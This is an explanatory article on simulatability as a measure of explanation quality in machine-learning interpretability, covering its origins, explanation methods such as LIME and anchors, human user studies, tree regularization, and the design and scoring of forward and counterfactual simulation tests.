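# Simulatability as a measure of explanation quality

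## What it means to predict a model from its explanation

Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can predict what a machine-learning model will output. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make models understandable to people, use it mainly to grade explanations. People who predict a model better with an explanation than without one have learned something about the model from it, but if their predictions don't improve, they probably haven't, even if the explanation looks sensible. Researchers have applied this test to small classifiers of text and tables and, in the last few years, to large language models. The observers have been people and, increasingly, other models.

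Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, trained a neural network to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labelled about 81% of sentences outside its training data. The network labelled one sentence, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. Suppose a program then explains this output, for example by listing the words that mattered most. A reader can see that the review is favourable without the list, but the list might help them predict how this particular network will label other sentences. Hase and Bansal also had an edited version that barely makes sense, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", which the network labelled negative. A reader who understood why the network labelled the first sentence positive would have some chance of predicting that change.

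Current papers, such as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), call the network whose outputs someone is trying to predict and explain the task model. Whoever does the predicting is the simulator. The simulator has to predict the task model's output, even when that output is wrong. If the film-review network, which errs on about one sentence in five, labels a glowing sentence negative, then "negative" is the correct prediction. This is easy to forget because the task model's output matches the true answer on most inputs, which also causes much of the difficulty in designing a fair test.

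### Why prediction

An experimenter can't directly check whether an explanation has helped someone understand a model, but can check whether that person predicts the model's output correctly. The person writes down a prediction, and the experimenter runs the model and compares its output with the prediction. The number of matches gives a score, which can be used to compare explanation methods, or to compare people who saw an explanation with people who didn't. People can also rate how clear they found an explanation, but those ratings measure their opinion of it.

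The idea of a mental model, a person's working picture of how a system behaves, connects the score to understanding. Psychologists used this idea to study computer users long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report for the US National Research Council, describes a mental model as knowledge that lets users try out actions in their heads before choosing one. Its key feature is that the user can "run" it on trial inputs and observe the result, which is what a person does when predicting an output. The report also recounts a 1981 study in which Mayer and Bayman asked students to predict what a calculator would do after various sequences of key presses. All the students had experience with calculators, but their predictions differed. Some expected an evaluation as soon as a number key was pressed, some after an operation key such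 as plus, and some only after the equals key. Asking for predictions revealed that regular use had not given the students a shared mental model of the calculator, let alone a correct one.

Someone whose mental model of a system is correct should probably predict it well. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) argue in *Anchors* that a person who is repeatedly sure what a model will do, and repeatedly wrong, can hardly be said to understand it. Inferring understanding from accurate prediction is less safe. The 1987 report uses the word "surrogate" for a mental model that perfectly reproduces a system's inputs and outputs but doesn't explain how the system gets from one to the other. Someone with a surrogate would get full marks on any prediction test without knowing why the answers were right. Perfect surrogates are hard to construct even for a pocket calculator, so few people are likely to have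 one, but rules of thumb that work most of the time are presumably common. Hase and Bansal therefore go a little too far when they write that the ability to predict a model indicates that a person understands why it produces its outputs. Accurate prediction is evidence of that understanding, and how good the evidence is depends on the test.

Predicting a model's behavior is also useful in practice, even without fully understanding the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* that people with a correct mental model of a system know what it can and cannot do, and therefore when to rely on it. Someone who can foresee a model's mistakes on a certain kind of input can avoid using the model on such inputs, whether or not they know the mechanism.

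### Where the idea comes from

The usual reference is *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised how their field judged interpretability. Some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and concluded that it was interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists, and then optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote that both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They had some sympathy with this, since people are the right test subjects, but it gave no way to tell whether two supposedly interpretable models were equally interpretable, or to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few stored examples.

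Their remedy was to sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the closest, domain experts do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with a system's help. The furthest involve no people and use a formal property, such as sparsity, as a proxy for interpretability. Simulation belongs to the group in between, where lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must say what the model outputs, regardless of the true answer. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Later researchers kept both names but generally made the counterfactual task a matter of prediction as well, so that the simulator sees the "teary film" sentence and predicts the model's label for it. Part of the appeal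 was that neither task needs a particular application. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a measure that would depend only on the quality of the explanation, which has proved hard to achieve.

They pointed to a forerunner, a 2009 test for topic models (programs that sort the words of a document collection into themes), in which people had to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. The idea also appeared elsewhere. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had published its call for an explainable-AI programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the previous August. David Gunning's slides for the programme list "What will it do" prediction as one way to measure a user's mental model, separately from the user's ratings of how clear and useful an explanation is. Poché and colleagues trace simulatability to a 2016 paper by Kim, Khanna and Koyejo on interpretability through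 examples.

The definition has changed little since. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) still ask how well someone can predict a model's outputs given its explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), they test this with human participants and with language models acting as simulators. The models and what counts as an explanation of them have changed more.

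### Six ways to explain one label

Hase and Bansal produced four kinds of explanation for the "bittersweet film" sentence, so we can see what information each would give a simulator. Concept-based explanations and free-text rationales were introduced to these tests separately, so we can only imagine how they would explain this sentence.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a feature attribution, which is an explanation that gives each part of the input a score for its effect on the output. LIME makes many copies of the sentence with random words missing, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a simple linear model *g* to the results. It picks the *g* that minimises the sum of π(*z*)·(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's probability for a copy *z*, and π(*z*) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the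 original. A cap on the number of words scored keeps the explanation readable. For the "bittersweet" sentence the cap was five, and all five words received scores smaller than 0.04 in size, against a baseline of 0.91. A reader would conclude that the label is secure and that no single word matters much, which would leave them poorly prepared to predict the classifier's output on the "teary" version.

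Because LIME's approximation is local, it is unclear how far from the original sentence it holds. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate this with the review "This movie is not bad", where LIME gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies that weight to a review containing "not good" will predict wrongly. Their alternative, the anchor, is a rule that specifies where it applies. If certain words are present, the output will almost always be the same, however the rest of the text changes. Formally, a set of words is an anchor if the classifier's output stays the same in at least a fraction τ of random rewordings that keep those words, and they set τ to 0.95. The program adds words to the set one at a time until it meets this threshold. For "This movie is not bad", the anchor is "not" together with "bad". For the "bittersweet" sentence, it is the single word "bittersweet", so once an edit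 changes that word to "teary", the rule no longer applies and the simulator can't use it to predict the output.

A prototype model classifies by resemblance to known cases. In Hase and Bansal's version, a network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, compares it with 40 stored prototypes for each label, and gives it the label of the closest one. The explanation shows the closest prototype and any words whose contribution to the match passed a threshold. Here the prototype was a sentence praising a first-time director for getting round the sappier parts of his screenplay, and no word passed the threshold, so the reader has to guess what the two sentences share. LIME and anchors work on any classifier, but a prototype model can explain only itself, so the reader predicts its output instead of the original network's.

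A fourth kind of explanation shows a path across the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible inputs where the output flips. The program generates 10,000 edited versions of the sentence, keeps those with the opposite label, and chooses one with the fewest changed words. It then shows the changes one at a time, with the margin between the positive and negative scores after each. The path for the "bittersweet" sentence ends after three substitutions at "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", which the classifier labels negative. The path is correct about the classifier, but the reader must judge whether "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" amount to the same sort of change.

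Concept-based explanations describe what happens inside the task model in terms that people can recognise. In the kind that Poché and colleagues study, a program splits the network in two, looks for recurring patterns in the numbers that pass from one part to the other, and attaches a description to each pattern. One of their task models labels biographies by profession, and a concept described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" counted towards "dentist". For the film review, a concept described by words like "tender" and "moving" might count towards "positive". A list of such concepts can describe the task model as a whole as well as explain a single output.

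A rationale is a justification in ordinary prose, such as "the reviewer finds the film simple but admires its humanity, so the review is positive". Language models now usually write rationales. When a model explains its own output, the rationale is a self-explanation, and it may come before the answer (chain of thought) or after it (post hoc). A rationale can imply answers to many other questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can, so a reader should expect it to answer "yes" about penguins too. But rationales also leave many answers undetermined. A reader could predict whether the model will say pigs can use chopsticks from the explanation "omnivores can use chopsticks", but not from "omnivores can eat meat". Chen and colleagues therefore treat the reader's mental model as a function that returns, for each new input,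 either a predicted output or "cannot tell".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers also grade explanations by their faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the definitions that most later work repeats. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a text generator trained on human-written justifications can produce plausible explanations with no guarantee of faithfulness. It may give an excellent reason for calling the film review positive that has no connection to how the classifier reached that label. They worry that a judge might read such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for the model's reasoning.

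An explanation can also give a bad reason for a prediction and still describe the model accurately. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished internet posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, LIME picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. These words are an absurd reason to call a text atheist, but they seem to describe roughly what the classifier had learned.

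Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what the model does, so it will misdescribe the model on some inputs. Because researchers can nearly always find a case where a method is unfaithful, Jacovi and Goldberg want them to ask how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

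## Models simple enough for a person to simulate

Some models are so simple that nobody needs a separate explanation, which could misdescribe the model. For example, a film-review classifier might add a point for each word on a list of ten favourable words, subtract a point for each word on a list of ten unfavourable ones, and output "positive" if the total is above zero. Anyone who has the two lists can work out its output for any review. In an older sense, simulatability is this property of a model, that a person can work out its outputs from the model alone.

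Lipton (2016) gave the definition of simulatability that later papers cite, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton took this to mean that a person given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) could work through every calculation behind the output in "reasonable" time.

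Lipton distinguished simulatability from two other properties that people also call transparency. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no tests) checks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. Algorithmic transparency is about training. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results, and mathematicians can prove that its training will arrive at a single solution, but deep neural networks had no such guarantee.

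A model can have some of these properties without the others. A linear model with 50,000 features, each the count of an ordinary English word, is decomposable and its training is well understood, but no one could run it by hand. A person could run a tree with three tests in seconds, but if a bank has anonymised the features as "feature 17" and "feature 4", an outsider couldn't say what the tests mean. The survey *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" differently from Lipton, applying it to the procedure that produces an output. This is closer to simulatability, but it requires only that the procedure can be analysed mathematically, not that a person can carry it out.

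A person can calculate every output of a model correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the features also include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so someone who reads the weight as the vaccine's effect could come away with a false belief about vaccines.

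### Why the type of model doesn't settle it

Lipton argued that no type of model is interpretable in itself, although people often call linear models and decision trees interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. His reason was that linear models, rule lists and trees can all grow until nobody can follow them. A schoolchild could do each multiplication in a linear model with 10,000 features, but at five seconds each, the calculation would take almost 14 hours. This is why researchers regard sparse linear models, in which training has set most of the weights to zero, as easier to interpret. With eight weights left, the calculation would take under a minute.

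A very deep decision tree is harder to judge. A tree with 20 tests on every path can have more than a million endpoints, too many for anyone to contemplate at once. But any single input passes through only 20 tests, so a person could find its output in a few minutes. Lipton noticed this and suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and one on the amount of computation needed for a single output.

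A neural network with two inputs, three hidden nodes and one output needs nine multiplications, a few additions and a simple rule at each node. This network is far easier to simulate than a linear model with 10,000 features, even if its hidden nodes don't stand for anything recognisable.

Whether a model is simulatable therefore depends on its size and on what counts as reasonable time. Lipton admitted that this is subjective, but thought that the limits of human cognition might confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since three orders of magnitude separate a minute from about 17 hours. In practice, researchers choose a cap. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which still uses Lipton's categories, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. A cap does not always reduce accuracy. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees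 as Explanations* (2023) compares trees at most 4 tests deep with trees that could go down to 20. The deeper trees were less accurate, and their explanations were well above five to nine items, a suggested limit on what people can understand.

### Measuring a model and measuring an explanation

To test whether people can run a model by hand, an experimenter can give them the model and some inputs, and record how often they get the output right and how long they take. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out that there is no standard protocol for this. Some researchers count correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and others measure how far a person's numerical guess is from the model's output.

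The relevant number for an explanation is its simulatability gain, the difference between people's accuracy with the explanation and without it. Hase and Bansal wrote in 2020 that earlier simulation tests had not isolated this effect.

Someone who has the complete model can always reach the right output with enough care, so a wrong answer comes from a slip or a loss of patience. With only a list of important words, even a careful person may not have enough information to work out the output. Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, where they distinguish an explanation, which may only describe features, from simulation, which also requires a procedure for turning those features into an output.

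### What makes a model hard to work through

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested the common belief about model types. They recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to run a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that converts its total into a probability) and a tiny neural network. They had trained the models on invented datasets with two to five features, which were easy enough for every model to reach 100% accuracy. Participants saw the tree as a flowchart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for each multiplication and each total. Participants then predicted what the model would output if one feature changed slightly. For the worksheet models, they could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

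The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so someone guessing would get each question right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time.

| Model | Correct on original input | Correct on changed input | Correct on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
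| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest. But on the original input, people did better than chance even on the neural network, and not significantly worse than on logistic regression, because the worksheet had reduced the network to arithmetic that many people could do. On the changed input, their accuracy on the network was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. They could carry out its calculation without learning how its output depended on its input, which is a problem for Lipton's definition if we want it to capture understanding. Running the network was also slow, sometimes taking more than 30 minutes.

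Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure that would work across model types, so they tried counting the operations a computer performs to produce an output. The count can vary a lot between inputs to the same model. In their example tree, one input reaches an answer at a depth of 5 after 17 operations, and another at a depth of 10 after 32. People took longer as the count rose. The paper's abstract reports that accuracy also fell, but this trend was clear only for trees. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. They saw no other type of model that large, so we can't tell whether they failed because of the networks' size or because they were networks.

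*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a later user study that also found an advantage for trees over networks. Participants predicted the outputs of a tree-shaped controller more accurately and more quickly than those of a small neural network. They did about as well when the tree was written out as a paragraph.

Operation counts treat all operations alike, but Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had used the rules to choose meals or medicines for aliens, about whom nobody has prior knowledge. For example, if it is rainy and the alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy or vegetables. Depending on the question, participants chose a suitable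 meal or medicine themselves (simulation), checked a recommendation, or said whether a changed observation would alter the alien's satisfaction with the recommendation.

There were six experiments with 150 recruits each. Lage and colleagues dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, and six people who had apparently wandered off, which left 367 of the 900. Among them, no kind of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. That isn't surprising, because these were people who could already do the task and whose instructions put accuracy before speed. The differences appeared in how long they took:

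- Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of weather and mood that later rules refer to, added about 6 seconds. Going from one concept to five added more than 20.
- Each extra rule added about 1 second, and each extra item in a rule's conclusion about 2. These effects were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. (The text says it was the recipes, but the regression table points to the medicines.)
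- Repeating the same condition in more of the rules had no significant effect.

Lage and colleagues conclude that designers should worry about new concepts more than about repetition or length. But their comparison between concepts and rules is slightly uneven. Participants had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip rules that didn't apply, so an extra concept lengthened the calculation, while an extra rule mostly made the model bigger. In Lipton's terms, the results suggest that computation burdens people more than size does, at least for rule sets of up to ten lines.

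People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept's definition was written out in each rule that used it than when it had its own line and a name, although the logic was the same. This result doesn't fit any simple count, and Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest the named version may have been harder to scan.

People took longer on questions about changed observations than on simulation questions and made more mistakes, probably because they first had to work out the original answer. Time limits had greatly lowered accuracy in pilot studies, so an untimed test can make a model look easier than it would be in a busy clinic. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a later experiment with alien patients that put people under time pressure.

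### Seeing the model and catching its mistakes

People might be better able to notice when a model goes wrong if they can simulate it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Their model was a linear regression that predicted apartment prices in one New York neighbourhood. One version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only a black box. The two versions gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so all the groups saw almost identical predictions.

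The first experiment split 1,250 participants about evenly among these four groups and a fifth that had no model. After practicing on ten apartments, people in the first four groups guessed what the model would predict for new ones. As expected, those who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made larger errors than people who saw no formula. This last comparison was not a registered hypothesis, but the second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

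The black-box groups had practised on the same apartments, so they serve as a baseline for the effect of seeing the model. Seeing it helped people predict the two-feature model's output but made them worse at predicting the eight-feature model's. The participants had every number they needed, and eight multiplications would fit most readings of "reasonable time", but presumably few of them did the calculation. Lipton's definition is about what a person could calculate, while these experiments measured what people do when given a formula and a dozen apartments to work through.

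To test whether people would catch a large mistake, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at about $1.5 million because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Although some participants could see this in the formula, they corrected the price less than participants with a black box did in both of the first two experiments. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the formula did not significantly change how far people moved from the model's price.

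In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model, and the difference disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people, used only the two-feature model and warned half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected the model less when they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were. This fits the researchers' main suggestion, that the formula's numbers distracted people from the unusual combination.

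They also suspected anchoring. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before giving their own, so someone who simulated the model well had just entered a price that was far too high. People with a black box entered a lower one because they seem to have assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the odd layout. Anchoring of this kind can't fully explain the effect, which remained in the fourth experiment without the guessing step. But if it contributed, some people were better at correcting the model's price because they had guessed it less accurately.

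Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that, on ordinary apartments, people followed the advice of a simple, visible model no more closely than that of a hidden model with eight features. On average, they would have done better to copy the model's predicted price. These results come from lay people and one linear model of apartment prices, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently. But they are good evidence that people can predict a model and still not notice when it is wrong.

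### Training a network that a short tree can imitate

If only small models are simulatable, people may have to give up the accuracy of large ones. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, tried to avoid this with tree regularization, which trains a neural network so that a short decision tree can imitate it. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights *W* to minimise its total error on the training examples. Tree regularization minimises

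total error + *λ*·Ω(*W*)

where Ω(*W*) is a penalty for being hard to simulate and *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. To find Ω(*W*), a program runs the network on a set of training inputs, fits a decision tree to the network's outputs, and counts how many tests an input passes through on average before it reaches an endpoint. This number is the average path length.

Training follows gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the total loss, but fitting a tree provides no gradient. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the tree's average path length from the main network's weights. It learns from sets of weights for which the program has fitted real trees, some from earlier in the main network's training and some random. The estimate has a gradient, so training can push the main network towards shorter trees.

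They applied the method to networks that process measurements taken over time, including hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With average paths of 2 to 10 tests, tree regularization raised AUC on the sepsis tasks by 0.05 to 0.1 over alternatives that included standard penalties on the weights and an ordinary decision tree. High accuracy could still require long paths. To reach an AUC of 0.88 in predicting which patients would need a ventilator, one network needed an average path of 60 tests, though combining it with a simpler statistical model reduced this to 28.

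The tree only approximates the network. The two agreed on between 81% and 93% of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital, where someone who followed the tree perfectly would be wrong about the network's output for about one patient in five. The percentages are hard to judge without a baseline, because if a network predicts survival for most patients, a tree that always outputs "survives" will agree with it most of the time. Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019 that where one small tree fits badly, the network could be trained so that a different small tree fits each region of the inputs, such as each type of hospital unit. They argue that doctors already expect treatment rules to differ between groups of patients.

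The 2017 paper describes trees with paths of up to 25 tests as small enough to simulate by hand, but it includes no experiment in which people tried. The researchers showed some trees to clinicians. A sepsis specialist found the ventilator tree sensible because it tested measures of breathing, but was puzzled that the mortality tree gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death. Such criticism is useful, but it shows that an expert could read the trees, which is easier than simulating them. A path of 25 tests is far above the limit of five to nine items and comes to about 77 operations by Slack and colleagues' method. Participants in their study made more mistakes on trees that required more operations.

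Wu and colleagues chose average path length because simulation means going through each calculation, and on a tree the path length is the number of calculations. They rejected the total number of nodes because it would penalise a tree that is short for most inputs and complicated for a few outliers. The alien experiments give this choice some support, since extra rules that people could skip slowed them down only a little. But an average can hide the outliers, and a doctor may most want to check the prediction for an unusual patient. The measure also counts every test equally, however much effort it takes. An intensive-care doctor can presumably apply a test of blood oxygen faster than a lay person can, and people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name, which no count of logical steps would capture.

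An alternative is to measure people's effort directly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) first trained many sufficiently accurate models, then timed people as they simulated some of them, and used the results to choose which model to test next. They compared this with four proxies: average path length, the number of different features on a path, the number of nodes, and the number of features used anywhere in the model. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked poorly by another. The proxy that best matched people's times also seemed to differ between datasets, though these were only trends. Speed may not be what every user wants. The paper cites a study in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

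## Forward and counterfactual simulation tests

Nobody can work through a large language model's computation by hand, so people who want to predict its outputs have to rely on explanations and examples of its behavior. To test whether the explanations help, an experimenter must decide what the simulator sees, what to ask and how to score the answers. Researchers have made these decisions differently, which is one reason their scores are hard to compare.

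### The two tests in symbols

Let *M* be a task model that gives the output *y* = *M*(*x*) on input *x*, and let *e* be an explanation of that output. Let *x*′ be an edited or related input, with output *y*′ = *M*(*x*′). The simulator is *S*, and a hat marks a prediction.

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim described it, the simulator sees an input with its explanation and predicts the output:

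*ŷ* = *S*(*x*, *e*)

The trouble is that *e* often gives *y* away. A LIME explanation, for example, includes a predicted probability for the label. More careful versions of the test therefore use explained examples only for teaching. The simulator studies a set *D* of inputs, outputs and explanations, and then predicts the output on a new input that comes without an explanation:

*ŷ* = *S*(*D*, *x*)

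For the no-explanation baseline, the simulator studies the same examples with the explanations removed.

In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees the original input and output and predicts the output on the edited input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* writes the two conditions in almost this form:

without the explanation: *ŷ*′ = *S*(*x*, *y*, *x*′)

with the explanation: *ŷ*′ = *S*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′)

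The two lines differ only in *e*, so a difference in accuracy measures what the explanation added. Because *e* explains the output on *x*, it can't simply state the output on *x*′, though it may contain clues to that output.

In the forward test, people generalise from a few explained cases to an unrelated one, while in the counterfactual test they predict how the model would respond to changes in a single case. An explanation can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, learning that the word "bittersweet" determined the model's output for one review may help a lot with an edited version of that review and not at all with a different review.

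### Editing the input, and declining to answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task was harder because the person had to come up with an *x*′ that would change the output. Hase and Bansal asked for predictions instead, since these are easier to collect in large numbers than creative answers. Predictions are also easier to score, because an edit can succeed for uninteresting reasons. For example, anyone can flip a film review to "positive" by replacing it with "I loved this film".

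*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) trained participants by having them edit texts. For each text, they first guessed the model's prediction, then had to lower the model's confidence in that prediction by editing the text without changing its meaning. After each edit they saw the new prediction, confidence and explanation, so they could check a hunch immediately. The task ended when they flipped the prediction or three minutes had passed. After every two training texts, they completed a test item without any explanation. Alternating training and testing should demand less memory than Hase and Bansal's forward test, whose participants had reported trouble retaining what they learned.

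People who can edit inputs freely learn from both the explanation and their own experiments on the model. To isolate the explanation's contribution, the baseline group has to be able to edit too. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues note in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that a machine simulator that can run the task model on edited inputs could just run the test item and copy the result. They therefore let their simulators read the task model's internal activity but not change it or run new prompts.

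In another variant, which Chen and colleagues use, the simulator may answer "cannot tell". It does so when the original question, answer and explanation together don't entail an answer to the new question, which then drops out of the score. What remains gives the explanation's precision:

precision = correct predictions / questions the simulator could answer

People disagree about what an explanation entails. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model answers that a monkey would not outlive a human, because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some annotators thought they could infer the model's answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?" from this explanation, because it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because it doesn't give the lifespan of turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues introduced the entailment rule to reduce such disagreements,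 but agreement between their annotators was only moderate on general-knowledge questions, and lower on a task about which of two replies people prefer.

Precision alone also favors narrow explanations. If an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer to only one question, and that prediction is correct, it scores 100%. Chen and colleagues therefore report generality as well, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers a reader can predict from the explanation. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it covers a wider variety of questions, whether or not the model's answers are consistent with it.

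If the experimenter counts "cannot tell" as a wrong answer, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people more willing to guess. Suppose someone answers 50 of 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 40 right. After reading uninformative explanations, they feel confident enough to answer all 100. They get the same 40 right, plus about 25 of the other 50 by chance, so their score rises from 40% to about 65%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* separately reports how often its machine simulators gave an answer and how often those answers were right, which makes this effect visible.

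### Hase and Bansal's procedure

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four phases:

1. **Learn.** Participants study 16 inputs, each with its true label and the model's output, but no explanations.
2. **Predict.** They predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, depending on how much time they have. They may not look back at the examples.
3. **Learn again.** They return to the same 16 examples, which now have explanations.
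4. **Predict again.** They predict the model's output on the same new inputs as before.

Hase and Bansal measure explanations by the change in accuracy from the second phase to the fourth, and they attribute any improvement only to the explanations. This seems a little too strong, since by the fourth phase participants have also studied the examples twice and are answering the same questions for the second time. A group that went through all four phases without explanations would show how much of the improvement comes from repetition.

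The counterfactual test has two rounds. In the first, participants see 32 inputs (or 16 if time is short), each with its true label, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predict the model's output on the edited version. In the second round, they repeat the task with an explanation of the model's output on each original input. The test requires little memory because participants can see all the information they need.

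A program writes the edited versions. For a film review, it generates 10,000 variants by swapping words for others that appear in similar contexts, changing no more than five words where possible. It then picks one at random, half the time from the variants that get the original label and half the time from those that get the opposite label.

One of the reviews was "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two". The classifier labelled it positive, which few readers would. The edited version was "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". In the first round, a participant knows only that the classifier labelled the original positive. The word "sucks" may have had no effect on that label, in which case the edit should make no difference, or the original may have been so near the decision boundary that almost any change would flip the label.

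In the second round, LIME helps participants choose between these. It lists "funny" and "moment" as positive words, which together with the baseline add up to 1.04, and "sucks" as a negative word with a weight of only −0.23. The edit keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with "bothers", so a participant should expect the label to stay positive, as it did. The prototype model's explanation supports the same prediction. Its closest stored sentence describes a film as not great but acceptable, and it marks "but" and "funny", which both remain after the edit, as the words that mattered for the match.

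Even here, LIME gives no weight for "bothers", so the participant must assume that the classifier treats it much like "sucks". On the "bittersweet" review, the same kind of assumption would have led to the wrong prediction.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal say their tests were the first to combine four precautions.

Hase and Bansal (2020) separated the explained inputs from the test inputs, so that explanations couldn't give away the answers. Three earlier studies had used the same inputs for both.

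The tests included a baseline without explanations, because people can often predict a model fairly well from its inputs and outputs alone. Without a baseline, we would count correct predictions that people could already make as a benefit of the explanation.

They balanced the test inputs so that each label had equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, which kept people from succeeding by guessing the true label. In the counterfactual test, they also made sure that half the edits left the output unchanged, so someone who always predicts "no change" will be right half the time.

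They also required people to answer every question, so that the score would not favour explanations that apply to very few inputs. If people could skip every review without the word "bittersweet", for example, an anchor built on that word would score very well. When they have to answer, they guess wherever the anchor doesn't apply, so their score reflects how few reviews it covers.

Requiring participants to answer every question makes it easier to compare methods, since everyone answers the same questions, but it doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from unlucky guesses. Someone deciding when to rely on a model would want to know which kind of mistake an explanation causes. Chen and colleagues' precision metric comes closer to measuring this.

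In both rounds, everyone working with the same type of data saw the same inputs, so no explanation method could score better just because it happened to get easier questions. However, each extra participant adds less information than they would with new inputs, which makes the estimates less certain.

### From predictions to a score

With *n* test items, the simulator's accuracy is the share of predictions that match the task model's output:

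accuracy = (number of items where *ŷ*′ = *y*′) / *n*

The simulatability gain is then:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

A gain of 10 points means more when there was little room to improve. For this reason, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

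This is the normalized simulatability gain. It equals 1 if explanations make every prediction correct, 0 if they leave accuracy unchanged, and less than 0 if they lower accuracy.

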